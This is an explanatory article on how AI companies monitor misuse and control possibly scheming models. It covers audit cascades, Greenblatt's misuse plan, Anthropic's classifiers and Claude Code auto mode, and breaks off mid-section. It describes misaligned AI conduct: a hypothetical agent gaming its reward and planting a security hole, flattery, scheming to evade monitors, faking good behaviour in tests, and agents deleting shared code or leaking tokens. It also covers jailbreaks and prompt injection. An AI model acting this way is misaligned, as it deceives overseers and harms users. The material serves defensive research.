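# Shared techniques for monitoring AI misuse and controlling possibly scheming models

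## Two adversaries and one review process

Companies that develop large AI models monitor what those models do, both in customers' use and inside the company, for two reasons. A person may use a model to cause harm (misuse), or a model may cause harm that no person asked for (misalignment). The review process is much the same for both: software scores activity, reviewers examine the most suspicious cases, and the company acts on the cases they confirm. Whether a tool built for one problem also helps with the other depends on the details of this process, especially whether the suspect is a person or a model.

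### The two threats

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an espionage campaign that had used one of its own products, Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. A group manipulated it into trying to infiltrate roughly thirty targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude Code did most of the work, but the people directing it chose the goal. The campaign was therefore a case of misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, in violation of the developer's rules.

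The other threat is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, describes a hypothetical coding agent that is rewarded in training for how many of its code changes go live. The agent learns to get changes live, whether or not they are good. Its developers are pleased with the results, so they give it more permissions and check it less. The agent then slips in a security hole that nobody asked for, through which it can later deploy code with no review.

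Shah and colleagues use a narrower test, under which a system is misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. "Knowingly" here means that the cause of the harm lies in the model or its training and is a factor the model could in principle predict. An assistant that jokes about death to someone at a funeral, with no way of knowing about the funeral, has made a mistake, but one that praises an argument because the user claims to like it is misaligned, since something in the model detects the user's opinion and shifts the answer towards it. A monitor might be able to find a cause inside the model, for example by using an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical state instead of its text.

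A scheming model is a misaligned model that hides its aims and acts to avoid being caught or corrected. The coding agent does this once it has its hole, but the flattering assistant hides nothing. Scheming is the hard case for any monitor because the model may work out that it is being observed and change its behavior.

AI control refers to safety measures meant to prevent serious harm even if the model is scheming. People who work on it do not have to settle whether a given model schemes, because they assume that it does and ask whether it could still cause harm. Shah and colleagues borrow this approach from computer security, where a firm also guards against employees who hold valid credentials and may be working against it.

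People are too slow and too expensive to read everything, so developers can use a trusted model, which is one they are confident is not scheming. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews the actions of a stronger, untrusted model. The trusted model is usually weaker, and this is often why developers trust it, since a model with little strategic skill and little grasp of its own situation could hardly keep up a deception. But a weaker model may also not understand what it is reviewing.

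### Monitor, flag, audit, escalate

A monitor is any classifier, model or person that scores activity for signs of harm. In misuse monitoring, the user is the suspect, so the monitor reads the user's prompts and the model's replies. Shah and colleagues would also let it use the same person's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the person, at some loss of privacy. When the concern is misalignment, the monitor treats the model as the suspect and reads its trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and results on one task. The trajectory includes the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

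Monitoring for misuse and controlling possibly scheming models rely on many of the same tools. For misuse, Shah and colleagues list activation probes, which are fast, use little compute and are easy to retrain; language models trained as classifiers, which take longer to develop but can learn subtler distinctions; general language models prompted to judge; and human reviewers, who are the slowest but perhaps harder to fool with tricks that work on models. All of these can score an agent's actions as well as a user's requests.

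The monitor raises a flag when its score passes a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. In the misuse setting, a flag concerns an account, and a wrong one may deny a customer an answer they were entitled to. In the misalignment setting, a flag concerns the model's action, so the user who set the task is more likely a victim or a witness than a suspect, and a wrong flag mostly just delays their work.

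An audit is a closer review, often by a person, of the cases that the monitor ranks as most suspicious. An auditor reviewing a user has to judge the user's purpose, because a criminal can type the same request as a security tester whom a company pays to attack its systems. If the suspect is a model, the auditor has to work out why it went out of bounds. The model may have misread the task, obeyed hostile text that an outsider planted in a file or web page, or pursued an aim of its own. If it obeyed planted text, there is a human culprit, so sometimes nobody knows which kind of adversary a case involves until the audit.

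This mix of automatic scoring and human reading is already ordinary practice for monitoring misuse. Google (2026) describes using it in its consumer products. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team.

Escalation is the response to a flag or a confirmed case, from blocking a request to banning an account, referring the case to the police or pausing a model. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports a similar routine for operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in fields as different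 as surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

A misaligned model has no account to ban. Shah and colleagues instead consider replacing the suspicious action with a safe one, auditing the incident, or shutting the model down and falling back on a system that the developers trust more. They think shutdown has such serious drawbacks that even a flag with extremely high confidence should normally lead to an audit first. Replacing an action can also be difficult, because doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent is driving a car at a wall, blocking its next command won't help unless something else steers.

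### Why most flags are false

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Because harmful cases are so rare, nearly all of a monitor's flags can be wrong even when both rates are very low.

Suppose a monitor screens a million conversations, 10 of them harmful. It detects 9 of the harmful ones, a false-negative rate of 10%. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations. An auditor who opens a flagged conversation at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a harmful one. Suppose a second, more careful check then looks only at the flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones.

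| | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Left after the second check | about 8 | about 10 | about 45% |

There were too many conversations to review before, but a few people could now read the remaining ones in a day. However, the process now misses roughly two in ten harmful conversations, compared with one in ten for the monitor alone.

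If *b* is the base rate (the share of all conversations that are harmful), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, then the share of flags that are genuine is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When harm is rare, that share depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. Here the monitor's false-positive rate is a hundred times the base rate, so false flags far outnumber true ones however good the detection is. Raising *d* from 90% to 100% would add only one true flag, compared with a thousand false ones. Running two checks in a row cuts the combined false-positive rate to 0.1% of 1%, or 0.001%, which is equal to the base rate, while detection falls only to 81%.

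This arrangement also keeps costs down, because the second check runs on about a thousand conversations instead of a million. It can cost several hundred times as much per conversation as the monitor and still cost less in total. But a harmful conversation that the monitor misses never reaches the second check. Shah and colleagues therefore want the cheap stage to catch nearly everything, even if it raises many false flags, and the expensive stages to sort through them. AI companies already build misuse classifiers for their products this way.

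The example is optimistic in assuming that the second check clears 99% of the false flags, because those are the harmless conversations that already confused the monitor. If the same things confuse both checks, such as an innocent question in the vocabulary of an attack, the second will clear far fewer than 99%. Shah and colleagues recommend combining techniques whose failures are "somewhat decorrelated", though they add that the research they discuss on one such pairing had not quantified the benefit. Ben Clifford writes that "none are wholly reliable" of the available methods in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers.

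The formula is the same for a hostile user and a scheming model, but its inputs are much harder to get for the model. Misuse happens regularly, and each confirmed case gives the developer another example for testing the monitor. An attacker who has to try many times also gives an imperfect monitor many chances to catch them. For scheming, a developer may have no confirmed cases. It would then have to estimate the false-negative rate from examples it staged itself, which real scheming might not resemble.

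### Where Google DeepMind puts monitoring

Shah and colleagues sort the risks from AI into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They set aside the last two. Mistakes involve no adversary, so ordinary engineering practice such as testing already goes a long way. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and call for new norms and institutions more than for measures a single developer can take. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, and their plan for each includes monitoring.

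Defenses against misuse aim to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would abuse them. Google DeepMind tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. If it could, the company trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts access, and guards the weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who has them can remove the safeguards. Monitoring is needed because models sometimes fail to refuse. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around its refusals.

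For misalignment, the first line of defence is again training, this time to give the model the right aims. Monitoring belongs to the second line, along with limits on what the model can access, and has to catch what training missed. A model tends to behave well in situations that were common in its training, so trouble is most likely in unfamiliar ones, and the monitor has to be most reliable there. The paper also warns against training the model on the monitor's verdicts, because the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it.

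Red teams, staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can test defences against both misuse and misalignment. To test misuse defences, the red team plays the malicious user. To test misalignment defences, it uses prompts or further training to make the model act as the attacker, then measures how much harm gets through. Shah and colleagues present this second kind of test as an extension of misuse red teaming.

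Google has adopted the same layout as company policy in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The possible safeguards against misuse include monitoring and analysis, account moderation and user verification. The list for misalignment has monitoring and escalation, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can do. Footnotes to the two lists cite the corresponding chapters by Shah and colleagues. Google also includes its measures against large-scale misuse in the misalignment list, so it counts some of the misuse work towards both.

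Google's misuse process, however, covers external deployments, because the company considers background checks and access restrictions enough, for now, against misuse by its own staff. The misalignment process also covers high-risk internal use, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. A misaligned model could do damage there before any customer used it, and a monitor that runs only on customer traffic would miss that damage.

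### Does it matter whose idea it was?

Richard Ngo thinks the field should abandon the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), based on his research at OpenAI, starts from the idea that humans use AI systems while they are tools, but once the systems are agents, misusing one means telling it to go off and do something by itself. Ngo argues that from then on, misuse and misalignment look identical in many ways "except for the very first bit", and he doubts that this bit should decide how people categorize the threats.

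He supports the claim with pairs of similar technical problems. Monitoring an AI system's behaviour and monitoring how users interact with it need much of the same infrastructure. Detecting a model that will abruptly switch to a different plan resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and certain inputs trigger. On governance, he argues that an actor's size and position matter more than whether the problem is misuse or misalignment. Terrorists and a state's military could both use AI to build biological weapons, but openly releasing a model might arm the terrorists, whereas it might help others defend against a state that would have the AI anyway. A misaligned model on a lone server is also a different problem from one in use throughout an army. Ngo instead proposes the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately,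 and he thinks it is usually unnecessary to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

Events since the talk offer some support for the technical half of this. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude Code for data theft and extortion. The criminal listed preferred methods in an instruction file but still relied on Claude Code to make tactical and strategic choices. A reviewer who saw only the middle of such an operation, when Claude Code was scanning and copying data, would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered it.

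Shah and colleagues in effect reply to Ngo, although they were not writing about him. They separate misuse from misalignment by which actor has bad intent, because the defences against bad people differ so much from the defences against bad AI. They accept that the two can mix. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, and a developer would then want both kinds of defence. But who can be trusted to help still depends on who has the bad intent. Against a malicious user, the model can help by refusing, and a second copy of it can serve as the monitor. Against a scheming model, the second copy might share the scheme and keep quiet, but the user can help. Shah and colleagues suggest that agents explain their plans and ask for approval before consequential steps, partly so that users can notice when something is wrong. Asking for the user's approval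 would not work as a defence against misuse, because the user is the person under suspicion.

Ngo is right about most of the infrastructure. The same logs, scoring software and review queue can be used against a malicious user or a scheming model, and a system can block a dangerous action without identifying which of them initiated it. His argument is weaker when a developer has to choose the monitor or respond to a flag. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest that one response to misuse is to insert text into the conversation telling the model to refuse. This takes little effort and is gentler on an innocent user than closing the chat, but a scheming model might not follow the instruction.

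## A 2024 proposal to catch misusers with unreliable monitors

A monitor that catches only one harmful query in twenty can still stop a person who needs to send a hundred of them. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposes a plan for AI companies based on this observation. Ryan Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control. The copy on Redwood's blog, titled *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, credits his colleague Buck Shlegeris with some contributions.

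Greenblatt is pessimistic about refusals because researchers had spent ten years trying to make models withstand inputs designed to fool them, with slow progress. He therefore assumes that a determined user can jailbreak the model, and that each monitor is about as easy to fool as GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. The plan doesn't depend on future models being sturdier, though they might be. It requires the company to keep the model on its own servers, so that customers can reach it only through an API, an interface through which their software sends queries and receives answers.

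### Bioterrorism

Greenblatt has in mind a small team of attackers that lacks top experts and would get stuck if it worked alone. A model could give the team many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He assumes the attackers would need at least hundreds of queries, possibly thousands. The rest of the plan depends heavily on this assumption, but he says he is not a biosecurity expert and does not know whether it is right.

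The company first removes biology, particularly virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training data, then checks that the model is weak in the subject. Most customers get this model. For those who need biology, the company trains a second version on the removed data and offers it through a separate API endpoint with much stronger defences.

Customers there have to prove who they are, for example with a passport, in what banks call a "know your customer" check. This makes it hard to open a second account after a ban, and it means prosecutors know whom to charge. The company also sets a higher price, perhaps five times the normal one, to pay for the monitoring and keep away people who could use the ordinary model. It trains the biology model to refuse questions about bioterrorism as well, though Greenblatt doesn't count on this much.

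An ensemble, a group of monitors that score the same query, then checks for bioterrorism and jailbreak attempts. The monitors should differ from each other as much as possible. One might use a model as capable as the one answering the questions, and another a weaker model. Some might read only the question, and others only the answer, a paraphrase, or a text with parts removed at random. An attacker would have to fool all of them at once without knowing exactly what each one reads. However, a monitor that sees less of the conversation is worse at detecting misuse, even though it is harder to trick. To save money, the company could run a random selection of the monitors on each query. It could also show them the user's earlier queries and the reason the user gave for wanting access.

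Human experts audit the queries that the ensemble ranks as most suspicious, perhaps the top 1%. They might also read some queries chosen at random, or a few from every user, which could catch harm that every monitor missed. If an auditor finds evidence of bioterrorism, the company permanently bans the user, refers the case to the FBI or another investigator, and considers suing for breach of contract. It may also temporarily ban close associates. An attempted jailbreak is enough for a permanent ban, even if the auditor finds no sign of a weapon.

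Ideally, attackers get no sign that they have been detected until the company bans them. Greenblatt considers a stricter variant in which people audit the most suspicious 0.2% of queries and the company refuses the top 2%, or passes them to a model too weak to help. This stops some harm immediately, but attackers can learn from a refusal which wording failed and try another. The company would then have to watch for users who keep rewording the same request.

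To test the defence, Greenblatt would hire several red teams, each with experts in both biology and language models. The teams would know the general design and could rehearse against a copy built from openly available models. The defence passes if a team can't get through about 50 varied bioterrorism queries without a very high chance of being caught.

### Cybercrime

Thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for a living. Greenblatt argues that unless a model is far better than they are, it adds to the damage mainly by making their labour cheaper, and that this takes an enormous number of queries to matter. To keep damage under $100 million, it might be enough to keep the total under 100,000 cybercrime queries, which implies about $1,000 of damage per query. The limit covers all criminals together, so the company can let many individual queries through without exceeding it.

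Monitoring for hacking is harder, however, because the main model will probably be capable of it no matter what the company does. The company can't confine that ability to a separate service, so it has to monitor all customers. Cheap, weak models would check every query. More expensive monitors would check a random sample, plus any queries the cheap ones found somewhat suspicious. People might then audit the most suspicious 0.01% of queries, a hundredth of the share in the bioterrorism plan. At 100 million queries a day, they would still have to read 10,000 daily.

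Companies may not be able to ask every customer for a passport, and without identity checks a banned criminal can open another account. In that case, Greenblatt would estimate the total number of cybercrime queries and the likely damage, and require identity checks if the estimate gets too high. A commenter on the post suggested recording the network addresses behind suspicious queries and refusing anonymous users who hide theirs. Reading customers' queries also raises privacy concerns. Greenblatt would remove some personal details before an audit, but he thinks companies should mainly tell customers that queries to powerful models are not private, much as emails to a contractor are not.

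A limit on total damage works better against ordinary fraud than against targeted attacks. The espionage group that Anthropic described in November 2025 used Claude Code as cheap labour, but against roughly thirty chosen organisations. An AI company could have kept cybercrime queries well under 100,000 and still failed to protect any of those organisations.

Letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) makes both versions harder, because a customer might give the model knowledge that the monitors lack and so can't recognise. Greenblatt suggests allowing fine-tuning only under large corporate contracts.

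### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose the company can afford to audit 0.1% of the queries to its biology model. Almost all queries are harmless, so this budget is in effect the monitors' false-positive rate, and an honest researcher who asks 1,000 questions can expect a person to read about one of them. Suppose also that, at this threshold, the ensemble flags only 5% of a skilled attacker's harmful queries, and that the attacker needs 100 answers. The attacker gets away only if the monitors miss all 100. If *d* is the chance of detecting one harmful query, *n* is the number of queries needed, and each miss is independent of the others, then

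chance of a catch = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

With Greenblatt's numbers, the chance of flagging at least one of an attacker's 100 queries is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. More than half of such attackers would be flagged by their 14th query. But a flag has no effect until someone reviews it, and a program can send 100 queries in minutes, so Greenblatt also suggests pausing accounts that have many queries waiting for an audit.

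He raises the objection that, by his own figure, if 200 people try, about one should get through, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. In response, he proposes setting a limit in advance. If the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company must either shut down access to the biology model or make the monitoring much more reliable, for example by paying for more audits. The company could also study the cases it caught to see how well the safeguards worked.

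If attackers come one after another, the chance that one finishes before the fourth is caught is only about 2%, because the company would have to miss one of the first four. If it reacts after catching the fourth, it never faces the other 196. The rule would help less if many attackers came at once or if audits took weeks.

The result depends heavily on *n*. In a footnote, Greenblatt mentions a different threat, in which a few very good answers are enough, so even 1 to 30 queries would be dangerous. He doubts that this kind of help matters much for bioterrorism, but says the disagreement might be a crux. A misaligned model could also need very few actions. The coding agent that Shah and colleagues imagine needs only one security hole to go live. If a model needs three harmful actions and a monitor has the same 5% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one falls to 14%.

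| Harmful queries or actions needed | Chance of a catch at 5% detection each | Detection needed each time for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 3 | 14% | about 78% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

A monitor that is good enough for the last row is therefore far from good enough for the second. Lowering the threshold far enough to detect 78% of harmful actions might produce more false flags than the auditors can review. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists how to prevent catastrophes that take only a few actions as an open research question in AI monitoring.

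The red-team test is also stricter than the worked example. At a 5% detection rate per query, a team that sends 50 queries has a 92% chance of being caught. Raising that chance to 99% would require a detection rate of almost 9%.

### When the monitors keep missing the same attacker

The formula assumes that the monitors have an independent 5% chance of catching an attacker at every query, which may not hold for real attackers. Someone who has found an approach that no monitor recognises will keep using it and go undetected. Suppose 20% of attackers have such an approach and the monitors still catch 99.4% of the rest. The monitors then catch about 79.5% of all attackers, so about 41 out of 200 get through instead of one.

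The chance of catching an attacker now can't exceed 80%, however large *n* becomes. A company that looked only at the average detection rate would miss this, because the monitors still flag 4% of harmful queries across all attackers, and putting 4% into the formula gives a 98.3% chance of catching an attacker. To notice the problem, the company would have to look at the results for each attacker separately. The rule about FBI investigations also becomes less effective, because the chance that somebody succeeds before the fourth catch rises from 2% to about 60%.

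Greenblatt says the plan fails if a user can jailbreak the answering model while consistently getting past the monitors. His varied ensemble is meant to make such an approach hard to find, and the ban is meant to stop people from looking for one. The 5% figure is an assumption, and he asks for experiments to test whether the plan works.

Misses can also become linked after launch, when one person finds a jailbreak and others copy it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company might argue that its risk stays acceptable even then. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one is for a hypothetical company with much the same defences as Greenblatt's: identity checks, classifiers on questions and answers, bans, and reports to the authorities after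 a human review.

Clymer and colleagues estimate how long safeguards would delay an attacker, whereas Greenblatt estimates the chance of catching one. Red teams record how long it takes them to get harmful answers, with extra time added for each account they would have lost. The company adds this total to the time an attack would take with an unprotected model. If a novice would need ten weeks to reach a certain chance of success with the unprotected model, and getting round the safeguards takes another fifteen, reaching the same chance now takes twenty-five weeks. The company then estimates how many people would persist that long. In this model a ban only slows the attacker down, while in Greenblatt's calculation it ends the attempt.

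They also assume that attempts are independent. They admit that some of their assumptions are false and that a company would have to compensate with cautious estimates. To test the worst case, they simulate a universal jailbreak, a simple way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. In their example, risk exceeds the company's limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a company that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within one month would be in time.

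The three-month figure comes from invented parameters and the assumption that a novice must work for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak allowed such harm within days, and that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause it. So a more detailed model has the same problem as the simple formula when *n* is small.

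### Objections from readers

Commenting on the online forum LessWrong, one reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* agreed with its plan for the near future but doubted that it would keep working. The reader argued that a model better than human experts at, say, finding toxic substances might give dangerous help in just a few queries. It would also attract governments, which have little reason to attack a model that is only as good as the experts they can hire. The reader concluded that companies would eventually need more principled security or would have to refrain from training such models.

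One respondent accepted this but suggested that the moment might come only after AI had transformed the world, for instance by making all human labour obsolete. The exception would be specialised systems that do most of the work of designing drugs, viruses or proteins. Their uses might be narrow enough for a person to screen every request, though the respondent still called the prospect "pretty scary overall". Screening every request makes the chance of catching misuse depend on the human reader instead of a weak monitor, but it is practical only when there are few requests.

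Another reader, who worked on testing models for bioweapon risk, thought the post had left out the hard problem of openly released models. Anyone can download these and remove the safeguards, and no company sees the queries. The reader also guessed that restoring dangerous knowledge to such a model would take less than 5% of the computing power used to train it. Greenblatt agreed that his measures don't help with these models, added a note saying so, and said he hoped to prevent their release.

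Greenblatt and the reader disagreed about how dangerous the open models of early 2024 already were. Greenblatt thought it unlikely that they changed the difficulty of making a bioweapon by more than a factor of four. The reader believed the effect was closer to four than to 1.25 but had no objective measure of it. A proposal came out of the discussion to measure the effect by giving biology undergraduates research projects lasting weeks, letting a random half use language models, and having experts judge the results. Without such a measure, a company can't say how much its monitoring achieves, because a terrorist it turns away can switch to an open model.

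A third complaint was that companies would gain customers by being careless. A student who works on viruses for vaccines might set off the alarms, lose access for a while, and move to a competitor with looser rules. This is less likely under Greenblatt's basic plan than the reader feared, because an expert reads the query before anyone is banned. It is more likely under the variant that refuses the top 2% of queries. An average user who asks 50 questions would have a 64% chance of at least one refusal, and a virology student's chance would presumably be higher. The reader suggested that a company work with universities and pay students who find jailbreaks.

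### "Good transfer" and separate solutions

In a note near the top of the post, Greenblatt writes that this style of work has "good transfer" with AI control. This seems at first to conflict with a footnote in which he expects the solutions for misuse and for catastrophic misalignment to "mostly be separate", with perhaps some interactions.

Both can be true because a style of work is different from the safeguards it produces. The style is to assume that the attacker can defeat the model's training, work out how many harmful steps the attack needs, set a limit on how much people will audit, and have a red team measure how much gets caught. A researcher can do this with a scheming model in the attacker's place. The formula stays the same too, although *d* and *n* may be very different.

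The safeguards themselves transfer less well to scheming models. Passport checks, higher prices, bans and FBI involvement work only on people. These measures also help considerably to make the proposal's calculations reliable, since the fear of a ban discourages an attacker from testing one approach after another. Even the monitor, which looks like the most reusable part, would need new training data, because one trained to spot questions about pathogens would probably not notice a coding agent quietly weakening a password check.

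One commenter thought that similar reasoning could apply to misaligned models of roughly human ability, because complex tasks require more intermediate outputs that monitors can read. Greenblatt replied "We strongly agree" and promised a post on AI control, which appeared eight days after *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*. The commenter's point holds for a long scheme, which gives the monitor many chances to catch it, but is much weaker for sabotage that takes three steps or fewer.

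Linked misses may be a worse problem with models than with people. Human attackers differ, so if 20% of them know an approach the monitors never flag, about 20% get through. But a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same training, so if one copy knows such an approach, most of the others may too. The 20% is then closer to the chance that nearly every attack gets through. If the monitors catch no copies, the model may be harmless, or the monitors may be missing all its attacks.

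Company practice in 2025 was consistent with the footnote. In August, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous biology capabilities, and that they now relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. The usual plan was to block harmful answers with classifiers. The post described the plans for misalignment as separate and much weaker. AI Lab Watch considered misuse through an API far easier to prevent, partly because a company can always stop offering a model widely if the problem becomes serious. Greenblatt had similar priorities in 2024, when he wrote that most people could do more good by working against AI takeover than against API misuse.

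The safety case by Clymer and colleagues contains one of the interactions that the footnote allows for. Its red-team results are valid only if the model behaves in the test as it will with customers, so a case about misuse needs an argument that the model isn't faking good behaviour. They argue that a misaligned model would be unlikely to have goals that involve helping novices cause large-scale harm, and that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through testing. The second reason depends on what models could do in May 2025, so a company would have to check it again for each new model.

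## A cheap filter followed by a careful check: Anthropic's misuse classifiers and Claude Code auto mode

Running a quick check on everything and a careful one on whatever looks suspicious is an old technique. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about monitoring Google's Gemini models, traces it to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a fast first layer rejected most examples and passed the unclear ones to slower layers. Researchers have since used such cascades to detect misuse and to watch models that their developers do not trust.

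Anthropic has built a cascade for each purpose. Its Constitutional Classifiers stop customers from getting help with weapons, and Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent from taking dangerous actions that its user did not approve. Anthropic has published error rates for both, so readers can compare how well the same design works against users and against models.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

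In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argued that a novice would need detailed, correct answers at nearly every step, and that only a jailbreak that works on almost any question could supply them. The best red-teamer in their tests got fully detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Greenblatt's plan also relies on attacks taking many queries, but here the attacker would probably still be missing some answers even if nobody closed the account.

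The constitution in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include common medications and high-school chemistry. A model that Anthropic trained to be helpful but not to refuse then writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software translates and rephrases these examples, and another model generates attacks to add to them. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless conversations that it collected from contractors, then trains smaller Claude models to tell the harmful examples from the rest.

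One of the resulting classifiers checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, predicting after each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the predicted harm score gets too high, the answer stops.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating new training examples. Sharma and colleagues mention model misalignment as one such danger but tested the method only on questions about weapons.

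Anthropic invited 405 people to look for jailbreaks in an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a successful one. About 183 actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. On a sample of their prompts, training the model to refuse lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%, while the two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so the company could not have used it.

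An improved version was far more practical. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals, and added 23.7% to the compute needed. But this version had been tested only with automated attacks, because the people in the bounty programme had attacked the prototype. Anthropic has since said that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers.

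An extra refusal rate of 0.38% is still high given how rare serious misuse is. If 10 conversations in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, the classifiers would block about 400 harmless conversations for every harmful one. This is tolerable only because a blocked customer loses just one answer. Banning people on the same evidence would shut out many legitimate customers, especially those who work in chemistry.

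### Escalating to a larger classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the question, because some answers look harmful only when the reader knows what the user asked for. This roughly halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious jailbreaks, meaning those that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The new classifier also took 50% more compute to run.

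They reduced the compute needed by using a cascade. A small classifier read every exchange and passed the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger classifier that made the decision. Since a flag from the small classifier no longer meant a refusal, it could flag exchanges on weaker evidence. Anthropic compares this to passing a doubtful request to a manager instead of turning the customer away. OpenAI's misuse safeguards also begin with a filter that takes little compute, though it looks for a topic such as biology rather than for jailbreaks.

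The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, but because it ran on every exchange, it accounted for 77% of the total compute. In the final version, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. When the probe passes an exchange on to the larger classifier, the system averages their two scores with nearly equal weight.

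Anthropic tried this version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Out of every 10,000 queries, the probe passed about 550 to the larger classifier, and the system refused about 5.

| System | Cost relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found / attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
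| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a large Claude model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The evidence on security is weaker because the red-teamers found few serious jailbreaks. One in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the older design's measured rate of 0.019. The three newer designs together had 8 serious jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helped, although the questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got as much detail from either cascade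 as from an unguarded model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the small classifier, after substantial effort.

The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates what the cascade achieved. The 2025 figure is a share of conversations, while the newer one is a share of queries. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the older design with newly chosen thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than the cascade. The cascade mainly made it practical to run a better classifier where it was needed.

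### Auto mode and the four threats

A misuse classifier can stop a harmful answer before the user has read all of it. An agent such as Claude Code can do damage its user doesn't expect, for example by deleting files or sending them to the wrong place. Claude Code therefore used to ask for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying close attention over time. Others switched the requests off. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether to allow a command, instead of the user.

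Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager: it understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would allow. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. It may have read a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants in a file or web page to redirect it. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see this fourth threat in practice, though it checks every model for it before release.

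Anthropic tuned the classifier to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because it had specific cases of them from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

Most actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode sorts them into three tiers:

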